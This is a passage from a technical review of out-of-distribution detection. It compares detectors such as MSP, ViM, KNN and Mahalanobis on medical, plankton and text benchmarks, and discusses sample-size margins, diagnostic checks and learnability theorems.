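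Robust training could still help indirectly if it makes the network rely less on fine pixel patterns. ROSS already scores noisy copies of images, but this may not make it tolerant of noise. Its AUROC of 58.8% at the highest noise level shows that the underlying score hardly separates ID from OOD images once both are very noisy. Li, Chang and Chen found signs that training against one kind of attack may not protect against others of the same size, which makes protection against fog or blur harder to assume.

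Detectors that are better at flagging corrupted images also don't tend to be better at flagging attacked ones. Kozyra and Reinert tested ten detectors on CIFAR-10, and the rank correlation between performance on the two tasks was −0.36, too weak with so few detectors to establish a trade-off. Energy ranked first on corrupted images and ninth on attacked ones, while ReAct ranked last on corrupted images and second on attacked ones.

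There is no direct evidence on whether adversarial defences make detectors more tolerant of corrupted ID images. The main results for ATD, ROSS and SaGD use ordinary CIFAR images as ID data, with or without an attack, and Stoica and colleagues leave real-world corruptions to future work. A full-spectrum test of the same architecture with and without the defence would show whether the defended detector accepts more blurred images of ID classes, such as dogs, and still flags OOD classes, such as sheep.

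## Repeating the test on medical, ecological and text data

In a hospital or a marine survey, inputs change when someone buys a new scanner, works at another site or photographs a species that isn't among the training classes. Detectors that compare an input's features with the training data often do better in these settings than on ImageNet-1K, but some of their gain over MSP comes from recognising the equipment.

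### Three medical benchmarks

*OpenMIBOOD* arranges 14 datasets into three benchmarks, each built around one classifier, and tests 24 post-hoc detectors on them.

| | Tissue slides (MIDOG) | Gallbladder surgery (PhaKIR) | Brain scans (OASIS-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | dividing cell, lookalike, neither | six instruments, no instrument | normal, Alzheimer's disease |
| Covariate-shifted ID | two other scanners | medium and heavy smoke | another type of MRI, another scanner |
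| Near-OOD | other tumour types, some from dogs | other instruments and operations | strokes, tumours, CT scans |
| Far-OOD | cervical and breast cell samples | bowel polyps, eye surgery | heart and abdomen |

Unlike a full-spectrum test, the benchmark requires detectors to flag covariate-shifted ID images. The stated reason is that medical classifiers are often trained on little data and may perform poorly on images from a new scanner. The CT scans count as near-OOD, even though they show the same patients with the same diagnoses, because a classifier trained on MRI is unlikely to classify them reliably.

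The full, all-layer Mahalanobis method had an average near-OOD AUROC of 96.1% over the three benchmarks. ViM followed with 80.7%, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance had 78.6% and KNN had 71.6%. MSP came 17th with 53.2%, and energy was slightly worse than chance. ASH, the best detector on near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, came 12th with 57.6%.

Low confidence was a poor sign of unfamiliar inputs. The surgical classifier's average confidence was 79% when it labelled ordinary frames "grasper" and 94% when it gave the same label to frames from robotic operations on pigs. On those frames, MSP had an AUROC of 34.6%, compared with 91.7% for ViM.

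Another cause of some low scores is that many of the test images belong to a training class. Only ten of the 1,000 pictures in the polyp set show a surgical instrument. The correct label for the other 990 is "no instrument", which is a training class, so in new-class detection they are covariate-shifted in-distribution images. MSP's AUROC of 28.5% on this set is therefore weak evidence that it misses new classes.

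### New disease or new scanner

All seven near-OOD sets of tissue slides contain tumour types absent from training. Two of them come from the same institute as the training slides, with the same scanner and staining protocol. The other five also differ in equipment or staining. Averaging the published AUROCs within each group gives these figures:

| Detector | New tumour type only (%) | New tumour type and other equipment or staining (%) |
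|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.9 | 55.5 |
| KNN | 56.9 | 63.5 |
| ViM | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 72.6 | 99.5 |

KNN and ViM have no advantage over MSP when only the tumour type changes, but they outperform it by eight to ten points when the equipment or staining also changes. The low scores in the first column may not be failures, because "dividing cell" is still the correct label for a dividing cell in another tumour.

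The full Mahalanobis method still leads by 16 points in the first column, but *OpenMIBOOD* warns that the method's overall result may be misleading. The method uses early layers, which respond to colours and edges and so easily detect a change of scanner. Its layer weights are also set using validation images from the same OOD collections as the test images.

This sensitivity could be a problem for brain scans. ViM separated scans made on a withheld scanner from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 97.6%, about the same as for strokes (98.2%) and tumours (97.0%). A hospital that started using such a scanner could expect ViM to reject scans of ordinary patients about as readily as scans of stroke patients.

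### Plankton in Daya Bay

Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, used DYB-PlanktonNet, a collection of underwater images from Daya Bay in Shenzhen. They divided its 92 classes into 54 ID classes, 26 near-OOD classes of rarer or less important organisms, and 12 far-OOD classes such as bubbles, fish eggs and severed limbs. Seven unrelated datasets, including CIFAR-10 and one of house-number images, formed a second far-OOD group. They trained nine networks from scratch, three times each, and tested 22 post-hoc detectors.

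The 92 classes all come from one collection, so a detector can't score well on them by recognising that some images come from a different source. It also means the test doesn't measure how a detector would perform in another bay or with another camera. Some ID and OOD classes overlap. For example, "Oikopleura sp. parts" is ID and "Oikopleura sp." is OOD.

ViM has the best headline results, with an AUROC of 96.3% on near-OOD classes and 97.6% on bubbles and particles, compared with 94.4% and 93.5% for MSP. But Han and colleagues report each detector on whichever network suited it best. Their supplement allows a comparison on the same network:

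| Network | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, ViM | Bubbles and particles, MSP | Bubbles and particles, ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.87 | 91.94 | 92.79 | 94.92 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.39 | 94.01 | 92.22 | 97.02 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.43 | 93.61 | 92.14 | 97.28 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.41 | 96.05 | 92.04 | 97.41 |
| DenseNet-169 | 94.37 | 96.26 | 93.00 | 97.56 |

ViM beats MSP by two to five points on bubbles and particles with every network in the table. On near-OOD classes, it ranges from 1.9 points behind MSP to 1.9 points ahead, so its value for finding new species depends on the network.

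The unrelated datasets would be a bad basis for choosing a detector, because with the ResNet-18 the Mahalanobis distance beats MSP by 17.4 points on those datasets but trails it by 7.7 points on the near-OOD classes.

Han and colleagues also report false positive rates under both conventions, and a detector can rank well under one and poorly under the other. OpenMax, an early method that adds an "unknown" class to the outputs, flagged 17.3% of ID images when it caught 95% of the near-OOD ones, the third-lowest rate of the 22 detectors. When it accepted 95% of ID images, it also accepted 89.0% of the near-OOD ones, the second-highest rate. The researchers favour the second measure because images of valuable plankton are rare and junk is plentiful.

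### New topics, new styles and typing errors

Suppose a classifier sorts customers' messages into deliveries, refunds and account problems. A new-class detector should flag a question about job vacancies, because its intent is a new class. It should accept "Wheres my parcle" and a delivery question written in legal prose, because both are still about deliveries. The typing errors are the text equivalent of image corruptions, and the legal prose is the equivalent of a restyled image.

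The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) also counts unfamiliar vocabulary and sentence structure as covariate shift. It describes large language models as fairly resilient to mild shifts but liable to fail abruptly on another language or highly specialised jargon. Word meanings can change too, as when an insult becomes praise in slang. The words look familiar but the correct label has changed, so a detector that examines only the input has little evidence of the shift.

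Researchers can make some topics new to a model by withholding those classes from training. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) does this for documents connected in a network, such as papers that cite one another. It withholds 10% to 40% of the classes, either at random or with the help of a language model that picks topics similar or dissimilar to the rest. Machine learning and theory, for instance, share terms and citation patterns, which makes them harder to separate than machine learning and music. The method produces near-OOD and far-OOD sets from one collection.

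Text data can shift to a new topic without introducing a new class. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) studies classifiers that label texts as human-written or machine-written, and both labels still apply when the topic changes. The study tested 10,000 texts from ten topic areas withheld from training. For 99.4% of them, the classifier's estimated probability was at most 5% or at least 95%. Flagging every text with a confidence below 95% would therefore have caught at most 60 of the texts.

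Performance also fell on unfamiliar topics, and that rule would have given little warning of the drop. MSP might still rank the texts usefully if the classifier were even more confident on familiar topics, but the threshold would then have to be very close to 100%. Training on several datasets together did not fully solve the problem.

### Medical and plankton results beside photographs

The next table compares gains over MSP in near-OOD detection on images, in AUROC points. It uses the last-layer version of the Mahalanobis distance. The rows for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K repeat results from OpenOOD v1.5.

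| ID data | Classifier | Best detector | KNN | ViM | Mahalanobis | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | KNN | +2.6 | +0.7 | −3.8 | −12.8 |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | ASH | −4.9 | −3.9 | −20.6 | +2.2 |
| Plankton | ResNet-50 | KNN | +1.5 | +0.6 | −7.8 | −39.4 |
| Tissue slides | ResNet-50, pretrained | Mahalanobis, all layers | +5.7 | +6.8 | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| Surgery | ResNet-18, pretrained | Mahalanobis, all layers | +5.3 | +31.0 | +26.3 | −10.0 |
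| Brain scans | 3D network, pretrained | Mahalanobis, all layers | +44.2 | +44.9 | +42.7 | +23.0 |

AUROC means the same thing in every row, but comparing false positive rates would need more care. The rates in *OpenMIBOOD* correspond to whole numbers of ID test images (11.05% is 20 of 181 brain scans), so they appear to be the share of ID images flagged when the detector detects 95% of OOD images, although the paper defines the rate differently.

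A detector's rank on ImageNet-1K is a poor guide to its rank on the medical and plankton datasets. For MSP and the eight detectors compared with it earlier across CIFAR and ImageNet, the near-OOD order on ImageNet-1K has a rank correlation of −0.47 with the order on the medical benchmarks and −0.50 with the order on plankton, using the ResNet-50. With only nine detectors, random orders would give correlations this far from zero about a fifth of the time, so the results don't establish a true reversal. They also don't support choosing a medical or plankton detector by its ImageNet rank.

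*OpenMIBOOD* suggests that feature-based detectors suit medical images because these images vary less than photographs and their datasets usually have few classes. The explanation based on class count fits the other results fairly well. KNN and ViM beat MSP in every row with 54 classes or fewer, and they trail it on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. But the tests also differ in pretraining, image source and the kind of shift. Training the same network on 10, 50 and 200 ImageNet classes, with the same OOD images each time, would directly test the effect of class count.

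### Building a test from one's own data

None of these benchmarks contains the wildlife survey's cameras or species, so the survey needs its own test. The survey team should first set aside whole sites and cameras, because a random split would put nearly identical frames from one visit into both the training and test data. The team can use some of the withheld sites for tuning and the rest for the final comparison.

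Species too rare to train on can serve as new classes without extra work. They may be unusual in other ways, though, so the survey team should also withhold a few common species, some similar to the remaining ones and some not, and train a second classifier without them. Raindrops, moving branches and other camera clutter belong in a separate group, since a detector that flags clutter well may still miss new species.

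The number of OOD photographs usually limits how precise the result can be. Hanley and McNeil published a standard approximation in 1982. For an AUROC of θ, with m OOD images and n ID images, the standard error is

SE = √{ [θ(1 − θ) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (mn) }

where Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ). Q₁ approximates the chance that two random OOD images both score higher than the same ID image, and Q₂ the chance that one OOD image scores higher than two ID images.

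Suppose the survey has 50 photographs of new species and 1,000 of known ones, and a detector reaches an AUROC of 85%. Then Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781 and the standard error is √(59.46/50,000) = 0.0345. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 78.2% to 91.8%. Other sample sizes give these margins at the same AUROC:

| OOD images | ID images | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
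| 50 | 200 | ±7.0 |
| 50 | 1,000 | ±6.8 |
| 50 | 10,000 | ±6.7 |
| 200 | 1,000 | ±3.4 |
| 500 | 1,000 | ±2.3 |

Ten times as many photographs of known species would hardly narrow the margin of error. A margin of three points would require about 270 photographs of new species alongside the 1,000 of known species. *Calculate the sample size necessary to estimate an AUROC*, an online calculator, uses the same approximation to find the sample size for a chosen interval width.

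A gain over MSP has a different margin, because both detectors score the same images and their errors partly cancel. If r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates,

SE(gain) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

With 50 photographs of new species, each detector's score has a standard error of 3.45 points. Assuming a correlation of r = 0.8 between the two scores, the gain has a margin of error of ±4.3 points, so a four-point lead over MSP could be due to chance. With 270 photographs, the margin falls to ±1.9 points.

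These formulas treat every photograph as independent, but a camera trap often photographs the same animal several times in a burst. If the 50 photographs are ten bursts of five, and the correlation within a burst is 0.5, the variance roughly triples (1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3). The margin for a single AUROC then grows from ±6.8 to about ±11.7 points.

The survey can estimate the margin from its own data by drawing whole bursts at random with replacement, recalculating both AUROCs, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences between the AUROCs is the interval for the gain. If conditions vary between sites, the survey should draw whole sites instead, which requires more than a few sites. In *OpenMIBOOD*, all 427 ID test frames for the surgical benchmark come from one video, so resampling them cannot show how much the result would change with another operation.

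## Finding out why a gain disappeared

When a detector beats MSP on one OOD set and trails it on the next, the cheapest explanations to rule out are chance, contaminated test images and settings tuned on the first set. If none of them accounts for the loss, the cause is the network's features, the way the detector turns them into a score, or a mismatch between the score and the target. The remedies differ, so it pays to check in this order:

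1. Do the classifier's features contain the distinction between ID and OOD images? To find out, train a simple classifier on labelled features of both kinds and test it on held-out images.
2. Does the detector use that distinction? Compare its AUROC with that of the labelled classifier.
3. Does high uncertainty or distance track what should be flagged? Look at the ID images with the highest scores and the OOD images with the lowest, and see what each group has in common.

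If the features lack the distinction, no new scoring rule will help and the user needs another network. The labelled classifier is only a diagnostic tool and can't serve as a detector, because it was trained on the OOD data. Its result can also mislead. With 512 features and only 50 photographs of new species, it may fail for lack of examples. If the OOD images come from another collection, it may succeed by picking up differences between the collections.

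### Two artificial datasets with opposite winners

Tajwar and colleagues compared detectors on 16 dataset pairs and found that the rankings change from pair to pair. To explain why, they built two small datasets of points in a plane, each with two ID classes and one OOD cluster. On these they compared MSP on a linear classifier with a detector that uses the distance to the nearest training point. Both methods classify all ID test points correctly.

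| | MSP | Nearest training point |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, AUROC | 0% | 100% |
| Dataset 2, AUROC | 100% | 32.5% |

In dataset 1, the ID classes are tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD cluster lies on the same diagonal, around (6.5, 6.5). If the decision boundary runs midway between the ID classes, their centres are 5.7 units from it, while the OOD centre is 17.7 units away, on the same side as the second class. A linear classifier's confidence grows with distance from the boundary. If the difference between the two logits grows by 0.5 per unit, the confidence is about 94% at the ID centres and 99.99% at the OOD centre. A detector based on confidence therefore ranks every OOD point as more in-distribution than every ID point. The distance detector separates them easily because the OOD centre is 12 units from the nearest ID centre.

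Dataset 2 has far fewer points. One ID class has nine points on a ring around (−5, −5) and six outliers near (−0.8, −0.8). The other has 15 points on a ring around (8, 8). The OOD cluster is at the origin, between the outliers and the second ring. It is closer to the decision boundary than any ID point, so MSP ranks every ID-OOD pair correctly.

The distance detector fails because of the outliers and the sparse rings. The OOD centre is only 1.1 units from the centre of the outliers. Neighbouring points are 1.7 units apart on the first ring and 1.0 on the second, and holding out half of all ID points for testing widens many of these gaps. As a result, a held-out ring point is often farther from its nearest training point than an OOD point is.

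Tajwar and colleagues fixed this by averaging the squared distances to all training points of each class and taking the smallest class average. AUROC rose from 32.5% to 100%, because a few outliers hardly affect an average. Averaging over both classes instead gave 0%, because the OOD cluster lies between them. The fix doesn't carry over reliably to photographs. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 as training data, the smallest class average did better than the average over all classes on house numbers (76.2% versus 44.1%) but worse on LSUN scenes (77.4% versus 82.7%).

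In each artificial dataset, one simple score reaches 100%, so the coordinates contain enough information to separate ID from OOD points, and the other score fails because of how it uses them. On real features, a scatter plot of MSP against distance, with ID and OOD images in different colours, can reveal either pattern: confident OOD points far from all training data, or uncertain OOD points close to a few unusual training images.

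### Separating missing features from unused ones

Li and colleagues applied a similar diagnosis to four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, two ResNets and two vision transformers. They trained a linear classifier, their "oracle", on labelled ID and OOD features and tested it on held-out ones. On ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle could not cleanly separate ID from OOD features.

They also ran a principal component analysis on ID and OOD features together, which finds the directions of greatest variation. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. The two results divide the detector's error into parts:

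1 − AUROC(Mahalanobis) = [1 − AUROC(oracle)] + [AUROC(best components) − AUROC(Mahalanobis)] + remainder

Suppose the Mahalanobis distance reaches 75%, using only the best components raises it to 87%, and the oracle reaches 91%. Then nine of the 25 points of error come from features that the oracle can't separate, 12 from irrelevant directions in the distance, and four from other causes. For the two transformers, the error from other causes was close to zero.

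But choosing the components requires OOD data. With the smaller transformer, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A detector can therefore improve on one OOD set because its distance emphasises the directions that matter there, and get worse on another where different directions matter.

The oracle is linear, so a nonlinear detector might make fewer errors on the same features. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in treating the oracle's error as irreducible, even though they call it a proxy for the best possible feature-based detector. In Tajwar and colleagues' dataset 2, the OOD cluster lies between the two ID classes, so no linear score comes near the 100% that MSP achieves. A high oracle score on held-out images shows that the features contain a distinction, but a low score should lead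 to a second attempt with a small nonlinear classifier and more OOD images before anyone concludes that the features lack it.

The same caution applies to the classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks that barely beat chance at detecting dogs (an AUROC of 53.7%). It was about 95% accurate on its own three classes, so ordinary training had not failed. Li and colleagues' evidence that the features of dogs and cats overlap is a plot of the first two principal components, but the features could still differ in other components. A low Mahalanobis score alone also doesn't show whether the features needed to tell dogs from cats are missing or just unused. Training the oracle on cats and dogs would show which is the case.

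Some of the error from irrelevant directions can be avoided without OOD data. ViM and the relative Mahalanobis distance are both designed to reduce this error using only ID data, but Li and colleagues found that they gave little or no improvement with the transformers. Li and colleagues did not test Mahalanobis++, which also needs only ID data and did better on average than the plain Mahalanobis distance in Müller and Hein's tests.

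### When uncertainty or distance measures something else

A classifier can be uncertain about an image because the image shows two training classes at once. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images in ImageNet. Classifiers were, on average, significantly more uncertain about these images than about other ID images, and output-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The opposite error occurs on the Textures class "striped", where the scores do no better than chance because the networks are often confident about stripes.

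How serious these false alarms are depends on what the detector is meant to detect. Flagging a picture of a cat beside a dog is an error in new-class detection, but it may be useful in failure detection, because the classifier can easily give a label that the annotators didn't. If most of a detector's false alarms are ambiguous ID images, it may be a good failure detector that is being evaluated on the wrong task.

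One of Li and colleagues' examples has this problem. They tested a language model that classifies the relation between two sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID data, MSP accepted 95.6% of the sentence pairs in a second dataset, SNLI. They count these accepted pairs as missed OOD inputs. But SNLI uses the same three labels and differs in its source, which is image captions. If the goal is to detect new classes, the model should accept nearly all of the SNLI pairs.

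Distance has a similar weakness. Using the Mahalanobis distance amounts to fitting a bell-shaped density to each class and flagging inputs where the density is low, but a better fit to ID data need not mean better detection. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix estimated from a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix. This made the fit worse, but AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

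They explain the conflict with a one-dimensional example. ID values are normally distributed with mean 0 and OOD values with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that models the ID data perfectly flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector with a badly wrong model, centred far to the left, flags large values and reaches 92.1%, the highest possible. It does better because the OOD data happens to lie to the right. If the OOD mean were −2, this detector's AUROC would be 7.9%.

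### Hybrid scores, outlier data, ensembles and scale

Li and colleagues argue that none of the popular remedies fixes the underlying problem: a classifier learns to separate the training classes from each other, not from everything else. Their evidence is stronger for some remedies than for others, and a remedy that doesn't fix this problem could still improve on MSP.

A hybrid score that added normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores beat both components on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, another hybrid, didn't consistently beat those two detectors either. Combining features and outputs can help when they fail on different images, but not when both lack the information needed to detect the shift. ViM beat MSP on Fi-ImageNet-1k with the three more heavily pretrained networks. It beat MSP by far more on the brain scans, although some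 of that larger gain may come from changes of equipment.

**Outlier data.** A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and outlier data detected new classes better than one trained without the outliers on most of six OOD datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look least like the outliers. Its accuracy fell by more than 10% on corrupted images and on photographs of the same classes from other collections. A user who needs the classifier to cope with blur could lose more from this drop than they gain from better detection.

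Li and colleagues also gave the network an explicit "other" class. They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples. The network then assigned bottles and cans to the "other" class, but not hamsters or mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Zhang and colleagues' results for outlier exposure only partly fit this pattern, because it also helped on some test sets unlike the outliers, though not reliably.

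The case against ensembles is mostly theoretical. An ensemble is several networks trained on the same data, and it gives two kinds of uncertainty. If each network answers "50% cat, 50% dog", the image itself is ambiguous. If one is sure of "cat" and another of "dog", the networks disagree, and many researchers treat disagreement as a sign of OOD data. Li and colleagues point out that more ID data makes the networks agree, even though OOD images still exist. In their demonstration on a single layer with three classes, using an approximation to the range of plausible weights, detection got worse as the training set grew.

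They did not test an actual ensemble, and the argument has a gap. In a two-class version of that layer, with a prior variance of 1 for each weight, the approximate variance of the weights along a direction v is

1 / (1 + Σ p(1 − p)(v·h)²)

where the sum runs over the training images, p is the predicted probability and h the feature vector. If the terms average 0.1, then 10,000 images reduce the variance to about 0.001. But along a direction in which ID features have no component, every term is zero and the variance stays at 1 however many images arrive. An OOD image with features in that direction would remain uncertain. The argument therefore applies to OOD images whose features lie in directions that ID data already covers. Training five networks on a tenth, a half and all of the ID data would show whether an ensemble's gain over a single network shrinks in practice.

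These figures are the shares of out-of-distribution images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. They come from Li and colleagues' results for 14 networks.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 71.0 | 57.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 54.4 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6 | 71.0 | 55.1 | 46.8 |
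| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2 | 44.8 | 48.0 | 34.4 |

The largest network, pretrained on 142 million images, still accepts about half of the new-class images. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit trails by three points with the ResNet-50 but leads by 11 with this larger network. So scale can create or remove a gain, even though it doesn't solve detection.

With this network, the oracle, a linear classifier trained with labels, had an error of just over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, or an AUROC near 95%. Li and colleagues stress that this error falls slowly with network size, but it is already low enough to show that the features contain most of the distinction between ID and OOD images. The larger loss was between the oracle and the best of six detectors, and choosing components with OOD data recovered much of it. For networks of this size, a lost gain is therefore more likely to come from the score than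 from missing features. Part of the improvement may also reflect exposure during pretraining. In a comparison of 54 networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, did much better on that set than the others, with almost no difference in ID accuracy.

### What learning theory rules out

Diagnosis can't lead to a detector that achieves the best possible result against every kind of OOD data. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved versions of this claim. The paper considers a learner that trains on labelled ID examples and no OOD data, then must classify ID inputs and flag OOD ones in a mixture whose OOD share it doesn't know. It calls the problem learnable over a set of ID–OOD pairs if, as the number of examples grows, one algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error achievable with its class of decision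 rules, at a rate that holds for every pair in the set.

When ID and OOD data overlap, a learner trained only on ID data can't reliably find the best rule. Suppose dogs are ID, sheep are OOD, and a fraction α of inputs are sheep. Half of all dogs and half of all sheep have identical features, and the rest are easy to separate. Accepting the shared features as ID gives an error of α/2, and rejecting them gives (1 − α)/2, so accepting is better only when sheep make up less than half of the inputs. A learner that has seen only dogs has to choose without any information about α. If it accepts and 90% of inputs turn out to be sheep, its error is 45%, when rejecting would have given 5%. Fang and colleagues show that no algorithm succeeds across all possible ID–OOD pairs unless all the rules it can choose from flag the same inputs.

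Detection remains unlearnable over the set of all non-overlapping pairs if three assumptions hold: at least one available rule flags each input, the rules have limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), and there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept. The first assumption is mild, and neural networks of a fixed size normally satisfy the second.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a stronger result that doesn't restrict the rules a learner can use. Any set of ID examples fits infinitely many ID–OOD pairs, and some of those pairs have OOD data exactly where others have ID data the learner hasn't seen. If α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) on all non-overlapping pairs. When 10% of inputs are OOD, that limit is 9%, compared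 with an error of 10% for a detector that never flags anything.

OOD detection is learnable only if the possible data are restricted. Fang and colleagues show that for suitable fully connected networks, detection over all non-overlapping pairs of ID and OOD distributions is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible CIFAR-sized images, so the guarantee has little practical use. They also prove that if the number of possible ID distributions is finite and the inputs are bounded, the problem is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the lowest ID error and to the lowest OOD error for every OOD distribution that might accompany it.

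Garov and Chaudhuri give more concrete restrictions, each with a procedure that works. In every case, they also assume that ID and OOD data don't overlap.

| What the user knows in advance | Procedure | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum gap between ID and OOD data | accept inputs closer than the gap to a training example | succeeds eventually |
| The same gap, and a limit on the extent of the ID data | as above | succeeds with a sample size fixed in advance |
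| A limit on how abruptly the ID density can change | accept regions where the estimated ID density is high enough | succeeds eventually, or with a fixed sample size if the ID data's extent is limited |
| ID data fills a convex region and has a density | accept everything between the training examples | succeeds eventually |

The first row describes a form of nearest-neighbour detection. "Eventually" can require far more data than is available, as Tajwar and colleagues' dataset 2 shows. Its ring points are farther apart than the OOD cluster is from the outliers. With so few points, a radius small enough to exclude the OOD cluster also excludes most of the held-out ring points. Many more training points would fill the rings.

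Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the impossibility results to AUROC, so the difficulty doesn't come from choosing a threshold. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work universally.

The theorems compare an algorithm with the best achievable error, not with MSP. They leave open whether some detector could beat MSP on every dataset of practical interest, and they can't explain why a particular gain vanished. In practice, they help make the claim more specific. A detector that relies on a gap between ID and OOD features should come with evidence that the gap exists for the inputs its users expect, such as new species photographed by the survey's own cameras.

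### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The gain changes sign between training runs | chance | retrain several times and compute an interval for the difference |
| All detectors do badly, and so does a labelled linear classifier | the features lack the distinction | try a small nonlinear classifier and more OOD images, then another network |
| The labelled classifier does well but the detector doesn't | irrelevant directions or feature lengths dominate the score | normalise feature lengths; choose components on half of the OOD classes and test on the rest |
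| MSP is far below 50% while a distance detector does well | OOD features lie far beyond the ID data, where confidence is high | plot confidence against distance |
| MSP does well while nearest-neighbour distance fails | training data is sparse or has outliers near the OOD data | average distances within each class; repeat with more ID data |
| Most false alarms are images of several known objects | the score measures ambiguity between labels | recompute AUROC without those images; test failure detection separately |
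| The gain appears only on OOD images from another collection | the score measures the image source | use OOD images from the ID source, and ID classes from the other collection |
| The gain appears only on corrupted images | the score responds to pixel statistics | repeat with an untrained copy of the network |
| A detector trained with outliers gains only on similar OOD data | the outliers cover too little | report results by similarity to the outliers, with accuracy on corrupted ID images |
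| The gain appears only with a large pretrained network | better features, or exposure to the test classes | compare OOD classes present in and absent from the pretraining data |
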